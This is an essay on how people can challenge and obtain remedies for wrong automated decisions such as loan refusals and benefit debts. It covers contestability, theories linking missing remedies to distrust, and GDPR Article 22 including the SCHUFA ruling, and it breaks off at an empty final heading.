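# Recourse against algorithmic harm and public trust in automated decisions

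## Automated decisions, harm and the ways to challenge them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or significantly influences. Banks use such software to score loan applicants, and employers use it to sift CVs. Public authorities use it to calculate benefits, look for tax fraud and pick out vacancies for jobseekers. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the person affected may want an explanation, a different answer or their money back. Recourse is any way for that person to get the decision changed or the harm repaired.

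The other terms are easier to follow with an invented example. Ana Ruiz asks her bank for a loan. The bank's scoring model puts her chance of repaying just under the cut-off, and the bank turns her down. Her file contains a court judgment over an unpaid debt, but the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. Without that entry, Ruiz would have got the loan. She doesn't know the entry exists and has only a two-line letter of refusal.

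Ruiz is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system to decide, whether or not it built the model. If a loan officer had glanced at the score and signed the refusal, the decision would still be automated, because the score shaped it. A decision in which no human plays a meaningful part is solely automated, the narrower category that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. Usage varies widely. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, apply "algorithmic decision-making" both to software that assists an official and to software that decides alone, and note that some writers treat "algorithmic" and "automated" as synonyms.

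### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

Computer scientists often use the term "algorithmic recourse" in a much narrower sense, to mean advice on what a person could change about their situation to get a different result next time. The bank might tell Ruiz that she would qualify if she paid off €2,000 of card debt. That advice could be accurate, but if she followed it, she would be spending €2,000 to make up for a stranger's unpaid bill.

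The trouble with such advice is that it assumes the decision is valid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast algorithmic recourse, which makes this assumption, with contestability, which starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestability at a past one. They add that the relationship between the parties also changes. An applicant who asks how to qualify next year is cooperating with the bank, while one who alleges a mistake is its adversary. The bank may prefer that she never finds the mistake, since it could be held liable.

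Advising a person on future decisions and helping her challenge a past one also require different facts. The advice has to identify things she can change, such as her savings, while a challenge often depends on things she cannot easily change, such as her race or age, which the deployer perhaps should not have used. Huang and Grote conclude that one explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

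Philosophers have also used the word "recourse" more broadly. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define it as the systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, which is much closer to what Ruiz needs.

A decision process has contestability if a decision subject can argue that the decision is wrong and have it reconsidered. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. That definition suits their purpose of testing whether explanations help. But Ruiz could have conclusive proof of the mix-up and still fail to get the decision reconsidered if nobody at the bank had to read it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, therefore include the ways to bring a challenge and the review itself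 in the concept.

A successful challenge leads to a remedy. For Ruiz, that might be a corrected file, a new decision, or money to cover the more expensive loan she took out elsewhere in the meantime. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts responses to harm into those that halt it, correct it, compensate for it or prevent it. A deployer can provide one without the others. The bank could correct the file but never reopen the application. Or it could grant the loan but not cover the extra interest, and keep using the name-matching rule that will harm other applicants in the same way.

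### From harm to repair

Ruiz has to go through up to six steps to get a remedy for the refusal. She must learn that software played a part in the decision, get the reasons for it, find the error and have someone review the decision. If the bank upholds the refusal, she must appeal to an independent body. Finally, someone has to provide the remedy.

People may miss the first step in challenging an automated decision, which is learning that one was made. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic accountability, notes that a job applicant screened out by software before the interview would not necessarily know that software did it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes changes in US federal policy on telling people. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to provide notice, opt-outs, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025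 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-outs.

It can be just as hard to find out the reasons for an automated decision. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), a University of Melbourne article, describes a case in which seven Houston teachers and their union went to court over the use of an algorithmic performance score to end teaching contracts. They argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations without more information. The company behind the system treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets, so the teachers could not see how it had calculated their scores.

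A person who is told the reasons for a decision may still not spot the mistake behind it. An employment record may be out of date, a credit history may list the same debt twice, or a public record may belong to someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the applicant typically knows only the data she entered. Ruiz could read that "adverse public records" lowered her score and assume the bank meant an old parking fine.

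If she does find the judgment, she needs human review, meaning reconsideration by a person with the authority and information to change the decision. She should not have to prove her whole case to get it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and a judgment bearing someone else's date of birth should at least trigger a review. Often there is no obvious place to send a request for review. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, critics complained that students had no process for appealing against their results. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those 230 got no instructions from the platform on how to appeal, or no reply.

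A deployer that reviews its own decision has an interest in the outcome, which is why an independent body may be needed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a "credible second look". For private firms, that would mean an appeal unit structurally separate from the rest of the company, with further appeal to an ombud, tribunal or regulator. The reviewers would need guaranteed access to the record, and the firm would have no say over which cases they could hear. Courts are already independent, but several of the organisations whose views Lyons and colleagues studied pointed to the expense of going to court and to overworked legal aid services.

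A person can win at a tribunal without stopping the system that harmed them. In the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government spent four years matching welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raising "debts" against recipients. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the government kept using the system, and many others never contested their notices. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

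Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest losses accumulate. If, for illustration, nine in ten people got past each of the six steps, about 53 in 100 would reach a remedy (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If any step were closed completely, nobody would. This applies to people acting alone, but a regulator or a group claim can sometimes help people get past steps they could not manage themselves.

North Carolina has written rules for several of these steps, but as of September 2026 Gaikwad and colleagues found nothing in force that created an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 US states, most of them from North Carolina. An August 2025 framework requires the state's agencies to notify people whom their use of AI may affect, but it also disclaims any enforceable right,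 so someone who receives no notice cannot enforce the duty. The state's roadmap recommended a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and staff to escalate concerns by December 2027, but it is only advisory.

Claimants there still keep their ordinary rights. If the state refuses someone public assistance, they can go to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a judge, and can inspect the case file along the way. That is better recourse than Ruiz is likely to get from a letter to her bank. The first step is again the weak point, because a claimant who does not know that software was involved has little reason to question it.

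### Early disagreement over who may contest, and what

When governments first considered how much of this sequence should exist, the question was unsettled. In April 2019 the Australian government sought comment on eight voluntary ethics principles for AI. Under one of them, contestability, there must be an efficient process for challenging an algorithm's use or output when it affects a person. More than 130 organisations and individuals replied. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms.

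The respondents broadly agreed that the purpose of recourse was to protect individuals against a more powerful decision-maker. Most also had in mind the existing ways to challenge human decisions, such as complaints procedures, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, and many stressed human review. They disagreed on the practical questions.

Some respondents wanted to allow class actions against automated decisions, or to let lawyers and other groups contest them for people who lacked the means. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner went further and wanted to let people contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future.

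Respondents also had no settled view of what people could contest. They favoured a right to challenge decisions with a "significant" impact, but many asked what that meant and who would judge it. The draft principle covered an algorithm's use and output, and a number of respondents wanted to add its design, training data and decision rules. These additions would hardly matter to Ruiz, whose complaint is about one false entry, but they would matter a great deal to an applicant whose file was accurate and who was judged by a bad rule.

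Some favoured review by the deployer, which is best placed to reverse its own decision, though the software company Adobe warned that compulsory internal review could heavily burden small businesses. Others insisted on review by an outside body. Very few asked whether procedures designed to catch human error would also catch software errors, an omission that Lyons and colleagues found questionable.

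This is early work, and universities and companies wrote most of the submissions in its sample. The sample is therefore weak evidence of what people who have lost a benefit or a loan would want. Some of the uncertainty has lasted. In 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues still blamed the neglect of contestability in computer science on the lack of clear formal definitions.

### Three things to trust, and whether they deserve it

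Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution, and so to be vulnerable to what it does. How the refusal affects Ruiz's trust depends on whether she was relying on the scoring model, the bank, or the wider institution around them, meaning the courts and regulators whose job is to hold lenders to the rules. For a benefits claimant, the wider institution is the welfare state.

Lahusen and colleagues make a similar division for public authorities. People may doubt the software's outputs, the authority's ability to handle the software, or the government's ability to regulate it, and addressing one doubt may not address the others. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the wider institution matters most to the general public. Most people do not choose to use AI and often cannot tell when they have encountered it, so they cannot judge each system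 individually. They can only judge whether someone seems to be setting and enforcing rules. The argument is theoretical but plausible. If it is right, visible enforcement matters more for public trust than explanations of how a model works.

Trust in automated decisions can rise as trust in human decision-makers falls. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) suggest in *Conditional Values* that some people may view AI favourably because they trust institutions to govern it, and others because they distrust the humans it would replace. For example, a claimant who thinks her caseworker is prejudiced might prefer that software decide her claim. The paper's data, from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, cannot distinguish between these explanations because the survey asked only whether AI was good or bad for humanity.

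Trustworthiness, or whether something deserves to be relied on, is a separate matter. It also depends on what is being relied on. In Ruiz's case, the fault was in the bank's records. The model may have worked exactly as its designers intended, and an audit of the model alone could have passed it. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) criticises policy that treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system, on the grounds that this draws attention away from the corporations behind the system.

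Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes four combinations of trust and trustworthiness. Trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one are both warranted, while distrusting a trustworthy system and trusting an untrustworthy one are both mistakes. If the bank ignores proof of its error, Ruiz is right to distrust it, and persuading her otherwise would leave her worse off. A well-designed complaints page could win her trust even if no complaint ever changed a decision. Gaikwad and colleagues see a similar danger in North Carolina, where published inventories and a roadmap might win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk for researchers to test, but they have not shown that it has happened.

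## The argument that missing remedies cause distrust

Automated decisions can lose people's trust by being biased, secretive or simply inaccurate. Another possible cause is that people who suffer from a wrong decision cannot get it put right. As a set of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, and wrong decisions cost people something.
2. Many of the people who bear that cost cannot get the decision changed or the loss repaired.
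3. Decision subjects know this, or at least believe it.
4. People are less willing to rely on a system or institution if they believe they would have to bear the cost of its mistakes.
5. Therefore, missing remedies lower trust.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. If Ana Ruiz's bank had no appeals process but she assumed it had a good one, this would not affect her trust until she needed to appeal. She might also distrust a bank that had an excellent process but never told customers about it.

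The conclusion is a descriptive claim about how people react. A normative version of the argument keeps premises 1 and 2 but continues with the premise that it makes sense to be wary of anyone who can harm you by mistake and does not have to make up for it. Its conclusion is that missing remedies make distrust reasonable, whether or not anyone feels it. Ruiz, for example, might keep trusting her bank out of habit when she has good reason not to.

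Surveys and experiments can test the descriptive claim but cannot settle the normative one, because people may trust the wrong things. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says trustworthiness is more important than trust.

The normative claim also leaves open which remedies a deployer owes people. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, because such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what people want from it. Someone could accept this and still think Ruiz's distrust is reasonable. Ruiz could do without an explanation of the scoring model if the bank reliably found false entries and reopened the applications they had affected.

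Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. Explanations differ on why remedies would matter to trust, and they lead to different advice about what to build.

### Remedies limit what an error costs

The simplest explanation is about money. Suppose a decision goes wrong with probability *e* and costs the person *L*. A wronged person challenges it with probability *u*, and a challenge repairs the whole loss with probability *r*. Then:

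expected loss = *e* × *L* × (1 − *u* × *r*)

Here *e* × *L* is what people would lose on average if there were no remedy, and *u* × *r* is the share of wronged people who get their loss repaired. In an invented example, a lender makes errors on 5% of applications, and each error costs the applicant €4,000. With no remedy, the expected loss is €200 per applicant. If 10% of wronged applicants challenge the decision and half of those challenges succeed, the expected loss is still €190. If 80% challenge and 90% of those challenges succeed, it falls to €56 at the same error rate.

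Both numbers have to rise for the remedy to do much. If the lender hired better reviewers and 90% of challenges succeeded, but still only one in ten wronged applicants came forward, the expected loss would be €182. If 80% came forward but the reviewers were no better, it would be €120. To cut the expected loss from €190 to €56 through accuracy alone, the lender would have to reduce its error rate from 5% to about 1.5%.

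The formula leaves out the cost of making a challenge. If that cost is *c*, a person who cares only about money will challenge when *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. A wrongful charge of €60 with a 50% chance of a refund is worth €30 to pursue, which is less than many people earn in a morning. A deployer could therefore make the same small error thousands of times and face very few challenges.

The expected loss of €190 also does not show how unevenly the losses fall. The 5% of applicants whom the lender wrongs lose €3,800 each on average, though they would lose €1,120 with the better remedy. Some losses are also hard to repair. If a family loses its home while a benefit appeal is pending, back payment will not return the home.

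If missing remedies cause distrust, people's trust should depend on how likely they think a mistake is to be remedied. Courteous hearings would not increase trust once people learned that the hearings never changed a decision.

### A hearing as a sign of respect

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached, gives a reason to value the hearing itself. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over a decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's own evidence and arguments. In their experiments on settling disputes, people tended to prefer procedures that left the parties in control of the process. Thibaut and Walker still explained this preference largely by results, arguing that people who can put their case have a better chance of a fair outcome.

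Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added another explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. A claimant who receives a form letter, for example, may conclude that she doesn't matter to the group. If they are right, a caseworker who hears her out could raise her trust even if she loses, because she would learn that she does matter.

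Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, apply this research to automated decisions. They report that people consider a procedure fairer when it includes a legitimate way to contest the decision. That can affect how fair they think the result is, whether they accept it and what they think of the organisation. People also see an appeal to the original decision-maker as less fair than an appeal to someone new, and tend to see slow and expensive procedures as unfair.

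The two explanations can favour different ways of handling an appeal. A bank could let Ruiz contest her refusal in its app, with software correcting the entry and rescoring her within seconds. If remedies matter because they limit losses, this is better than meeting a loan officer in six weeks. But Lyons and colleagues warn that people might see such a process as less fair because it is unfamiliar and lacks a human touch.

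This research differs from the claim about trust in two ways. Much of it concerns courts, managers and other human authorities, who can show respect or contempt in a way that a credit score perhaps cannot. Perceived fairness is also not the same as trust. Ruiz might think her hearing was fair and still move her savings to another bank because this one mixes up its customers.

If being heard raises trust by itself, a deployer could gain trust by holding hearings instead of repairing harm. That would support the descriptive claim but not the normative one.

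### Recourse and the ability to plan

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the whole plan fails. They argue that people can make long plans like this only if they can trust that there will be some way to overcome obstacles.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a modally robust good, one that provides a benefit across many possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. Friendship is such a good because a friend, unlike a fair-weather friend, would still favour you if you fell ill or ran out of money. They distinguish getting one decision reversed from being able to get harmful decisions reversed generally. If Ruiz got her loan because her cousin happened to work at the bank, she would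 have had a decision reversed, but she would not have recourse in their sense, because she could not have done the same at any other bank.

Recourse can therefore benefit people who never use it. Someone who knows that a wrongful refusal would not be final can risk leaving a job for a training course. The example of the invented lender shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plan depends on four separate decisions, each with a 5% chance of error. The chance that at least one error goes unrepaired is about 18% with the weaker remedy and, if repairs come in time, about 5.5% with the stronger one.

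People with few resources stand to lose the most. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study of people whose driving licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of those people, 42% reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those who lost jobs could not find another.

A student who is told what grade a course requires, and spends a year reaching it, may find that the university has since raised the requirement. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that such advice should either stay binding or carry an expiry date. They also want to let representatives act for people who cannot act for themselves, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay.

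An argument from dignity also supports recourse, without relying on its consequences. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, human dignity lies in the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. The argument is that recourse protects that capacity.

One objection is that recourse gives more work to people who are already struggling. The people who most need it often have the least time, money and influence. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that a society can reduce insecurity and provide recourse at the same time. They add that the well-off already have recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, so the aim is to distribute it better. This answers the charge that recourse is a distraction, but if poorer people cannot use a right to recourse, *u* stays close to zero for them.

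This argument mainly supports the normative claim that missing remedies justify distrust. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that there is little reason to apply for a benefit if the authorities may falsely accuse you of fraud and leave you no reasonable way to clear your name, as happened under Robodebt. That is a good reason for distrust, but it doesn't show whether people become more trusting when they gain recourse, which is an empirical question.

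### Enforcement that the public can see

All of these explanations concern a person who knows, or at least imagines, that a system has decided something about her. Knowles and Richards instead think most people judge whether to trust AI by whether anyone seems to be enforcing rules on it. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that an institution depends on shared symbols, accepted norms and the power to enforce those norms. When people see rule-breakers go unpunished, they stop taking the rules seriously.

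Knowles and Richards therefore want regulators and companies to acknowledge publicly when they find a harmful system and shut it down. They also suggest that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, because it might imply that people have to check the system themselves when they should be able to leave that to a competent authority.

Individual remedies play a supporting role in this account. Lawsuits help establish what counts as unacceptable, and Knowles and Richards would like a stock of precedents, similar to case law. But they do not expect lawsuits to be enough, because discrimination by software is hard to detect and its victims are less likely to go to court.

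If they are right, premise 2 identifies the wrong gap. A confidential settlement would compensate Ruiz for the loss but leave public trust unchanged, and a well-publicised fine might raise public trust even if Ruiz received nothing.

### Whether enforceable remedies crowd out trust

Some research suggests that enforcement can replace trust or even damage it. If a bank treats Ruiz well only because a court would otherwise force it to, she learns little about the bank's intentions.

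Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment on contracts and trust by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. One player could keep $8 or give it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some participants heard that the second player had opted for a binding contract and, after two of the four rounds, that the same player had now rejected it. They always handed over the money with the contract, but only about 40% of the time without it. Participants who never had a contract handed over the money about 86% of the time at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that the contract had kept players from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness.

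Fines can have a similar effect. In three experiments reported in *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), participants who had experienced a penalty for selfish choices trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had not. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), the researchers told 124 Leiden students that they were playing in groups of four. Each had ten chips to keep or put into a common fund, and the group earned a bonus if the fund reached 30. Some students had to pay a small fine for every chip they kept, which the researchers offset by raising the value of the chips. These students were more pessimistic about groups reaching the target, and the researchers suggest that having a sanction may create the need for one.

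These findings are a better argument against withdrawing a remedy than against introducing one, because players handed over their money more often while the contract was in force than players without a contract did. The later drop may also have another cause, since a partner who rejects a contract halfway through gives the other player fairly good reason for distrust. Such a rejection cannot explain the pessimism in Leiden, where the experimenter imposed the fine.

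Other experiments suggest the opposite. Robbins (2016, *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*) asked 1,388 people how much they would trust various imaginary car mechanics, and another 1,419 how much they would trust a student to finish a share of a group project. On a scale from 0 to 10, a binding contract raised trust by 0.61 points for the mechanic and 0.37 for the student. The prospect of fines raised it by 0.75 and 0.56. Non-binding promises made little or no difference.

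The effect depended on how people explained their ratings. Fines added 1.41 points among those who attributed their rating of the mechanic entirely to the situation, compared with 0.28 among those who attributed it entirely to the mechanic. But Robbins did not assign these explanations at random, so they may be a result of trust as well as a cause. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and nobody lost a protection they had been counting on.

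Part of the dispute is over what "trust" means. If a customer has confidence in a mechanic because the mechanic fears a fine, Robbins counts that as trust. Some psychologists call it "assurance" and reserve "trust" for confidence in a person's motives. If trust means willingness to rely on someone, assurance is a form of trust, and an enforceable remedy can create it. The crowding-out experiments suggest that this kind of trust may weaken if the remedy disappears.

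Crowding out also requires that people already have some belief in the other party's goodwill. Few borrowers think banks lend out of kindness, so they have little of that belief to lose. Patients may have more to lose with their doctors. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, found that the harm done by sanctions depended on how much people already trusted the group and the authority imposing the sanctions.

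Research on companies is also divided. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger as a challenge to the idea that contracts undermine trust. Lumineau's *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (2017) treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes. If that distinction applies to banks and their customers, a good appeals process might stop Ruiz from distrusting her bank without making her trust it.

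Enforcing rules consistently may matter as much as enforcing them at all. *Procedural justice in punishment systems* (Van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset, 2008) reports two experiments in which people cooperated less when only some rule-breakers would be punished than when all would be. By analogy, a regulator that pursued small lenders and ignored large ones could do harm that an even-handed regulator would not.

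Remedies face a more serious limit when people doubt an institution's values. *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust* argues that formal rules and contracts address doubts about whether someone will perform a task reliably, but not doubts about whether they share one's values. Duke Fuqua's *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It* makes the related point that people can often forgive lapses in reliability, but see a clash of values when the problem seems built into an institution's policies or culture. Ruiz might forgive a mix-up over names, but if she discovered that the bank had known about its faulty matching rule for years, a refund probably wouldn't restore her trust.

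### More accountability without more trust

O'Neill raised a different doubt in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures. The publisher's note in Diversity Reading List's *A Question of Trust*, an entry on the book of the lectures, describes this doubt as whether complex systems of accountability and control themselves damage trust. BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) quotes O'Neill's complaint that public servants had to account to regulators and inspectors in "excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail". The programme's presenter, a former inspector, defended the culture of accountability. O'Neill still wanted accountability, and Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* describes a call for more intelligent forms of it.

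The complaint is mostly about reporting to inspectors, which is different from giving people a remedy. A benefits office could send inspectors forty performance figures a month and still give a claimant no way to get her payments restored. An appeal would concern one decision and require only the records behind it.

O'Neill's doubt is more of a problem for Knowles and Richards, whose proposal depends on documentation and audits. They can answer that the documents would go to experts with the skill to judge them and the power to act, but that answer holds only if the experts do act. Remedies could also turn into the kind of reporting O'Neill criticised. If a bank had to publish the share of complaints it closed within 30 days, its staff might close complaints quickly without resolving them.

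### Bad results and earlier distrust

Perhaps Ruiz distrusts the bank only because it refused her the loan, and would feel the same if it had offered an appeal. This is hard to rule out by asking people who have dealt with automated systems, because the people who look for an appeal mostly got a bad result. Winning an appeal also changes the result, so someone who wins may just be pleased to have the money.

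This is barely an objection if remedies matter because they limit losses, since their purpose is then to improve results. It is a stronger objection to the idea that people value the hearing itself. O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that food shortages need not topple a government if people trust it and its rationing system, as the Second World War showed. People can apparently tolerate a bad result if they trust the way it was reached. But wartime solidarity may explain some of that patience, and someone refused a loan has no such reason to be patient.

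If results were all that mattered, deployers might do better to spend their money on accuracy than on appeals. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would reply that no one can make these systems infallible, so some wrong decisions will always need repair.

Distrust could also be the cause, by deterring people from using remedies that exist. Suppose an appeal against a €4,000 loss costs €500 in time and fees and succeeds nine times in ten. Anyone who knew the odds would appeal, because they would expect to recover €3,600 on average. A claimant who thought the chance was only one in ten would expect €400 and would not appeal. A researcher who later found few appeals and little trust might wrongly blame the appeals process for the distrust.

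Some distrust does seem to come first. Knowles and Richards argue that old stories about machines escaping human control, and news coverage of scandals, gave many people a bad impression of AI from the start. Distrust can then discourage people from appealing, and when few people appeal, few hear of anyone winning, so the belief that appeals are pointless survives. If an authority once ignored complaints, a much better process might therefore make little difference for years. The missing remedy would still have caused the distrust in that case, even though providing one later did not quickly restore trust.

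### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions. A good test of them would independently randomise whether people get a favourable decision and whether they can appeal. It would measure trust before the decision, after it and after any appeal. A public authority could run a similar test by opening a new appeal route in randomly chosen offices first.

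| Explanation | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Remedies limit losses | Trust rises with the believed chance of repair, and more when the possible loss is larger. Hearings that never change a decision have no lasting effect. |
| A hearing signals respect | Trust is higher among people who appealed and lost than among people who got the same result with no chance to appeal. |
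| Recourse makes planning possible | Trust rises even among people who have never had a refusal, and they take on longer or riskier plans. |
| Visible enforcement reassures the public | Trust rises after a publicised penalty, even among people with no new right to appeal, but not after confidential repayments. |
| Enforcement crowds out trust | Trust after the removal of an appeal route is lower than in places that never had one. |
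| People mind only the result | Among people with the same final result, those who could appeal and those who could not are equally trusting. |
| Distrust comes first | Low trust before the decision predicts who will not appeal, and opening a route does little to change it. |

People who appeal and lose are especially informative because they have had a hearing but no better result. Because people who choose to appeal may have been more trusting from the start, researchers would also need to compare everyone offered an appeal with everyone not offered one.

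Several of these explanations could be true at once. A publicised fine might reassure people who have never applied for a loan, while Ruiz still wants her file corrected. The tests would then have to measure how large each effect is for different groups of people.

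## Data protection rights to be told, to get reasons and to contest

If Ana Ruiz lives in the European Union, she already has some legal rights against her bank. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, lets people find out that software made a decision about them, get an explanation of it and contest it. All three rights depend largely on Article 22, which covers only some automated decisions.

Limits on fully automated decisions go back to a French law of January 1978, which stopped courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended them to other kinds of decision in 1995, and the GDPR kept them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

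### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The deployer, which the GDPR calls the "controller", can lawfully make such a decision only if an exception applies.

Few cases fail because no decision was made. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Software that only set the order in which staff opened applications would probably not be making a decision, as long as the order didn't affect who got a loan.

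Many more decisions fall outside Article 22 because a person took part. If a loan officer reads Ruiz's file, weighs the score against her salary and savings, and refuses her, Article 22 does not apply, even though the officer relied on the same false court judgment. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary, stresses that the person must actually deliberate, and European data protection regulators wrote in 2017 that a "token review" would not be enough. But a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to add a person at the end of the process, and an applicant cannot see how much that person does.

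Other decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because their effects are too minor. Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect, and refusing a loan or a job can be similarly significant, but choosing which advertisement someone sees usually is not. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) describes a less obvious case. An Austrian consumer association sued the online shop Universal Versand for automatically refusing some customers the option to pay later or in instalments. An Austrian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether these rules apply. The effect of a refusal depends on the customer's savings, since someone without any might have to do without a washing machine that others could pay for by card.

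A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Ruiz's bank would probably rely on the first exception and argue that it couldn't process thousands of applications without software. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how strictly one reads "necessary", since automation is arguably just convenient if staff could do the job at a higher cost. A benefits office would more likely rely on legal authorisation. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

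When a deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Oddly, these rules would let Ruiz contest the refusal under Article 22 if software alone had refused her under the contract exception, but not if a conscientious loan officer had made the same mistake. In the officer's case, she would still have the general right under Article 15 to a copy of her data, which would show the false judgment, but the bank would have no duty under Article 22 to reconsider.

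### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The article grants a "right" and appears among the other rights of individuals, which suggests that it only lets people object. But it makes an exception for explicit consent, which would be strange if a bank could already automate decisions about anyone who had not objected. The GDPR also has a separate right to object, in Article 21, which supports reading Article 22 as a ban.

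Whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object matters most to people who don't know their rights. Suppose a lender automates 100,000 refusals with no exception to rely on, and 1% of the applicants know enough to object. If Article 22 only lets people object, 99,000 refusals stand, but if it is a ban, all 100,000 are unlawful and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a Dutch data protection authority survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

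Regulators read Article 22 as a ban in their 2017 guidelines. The CJEU agreed in December 2023, calling the article a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. That settled the question for the courts, but the European Commission has since proposed changing the text.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The 2023 ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders and other businesses.

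In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

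If that last argument had worked, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA claimed that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

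Credit agencies therefore need an exception to score people in this way, and must explain the scores. But if banks often lent to people with poor scores, the scores would not be decisive and might fall outside Article 22. Applicants cannot know how often that happens, because the banks hold the figures.

The ruling's implications are also less clear for a bank that runs its own model, as Ruiz's does. The CJEU was worried about a chain of companies in which no one had to answer for the score, but a bank with its own model has all the information. If its loan officers almost always follow the score, Ruiz could argue that the score is the real decision, but the bank would reply that its officers are free to depart from it.

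OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled three and a half years later. Even then, it only interpreted the law and left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. By that stage, SCHUFA said it had already erased the score.

### An explanation that helps a person object

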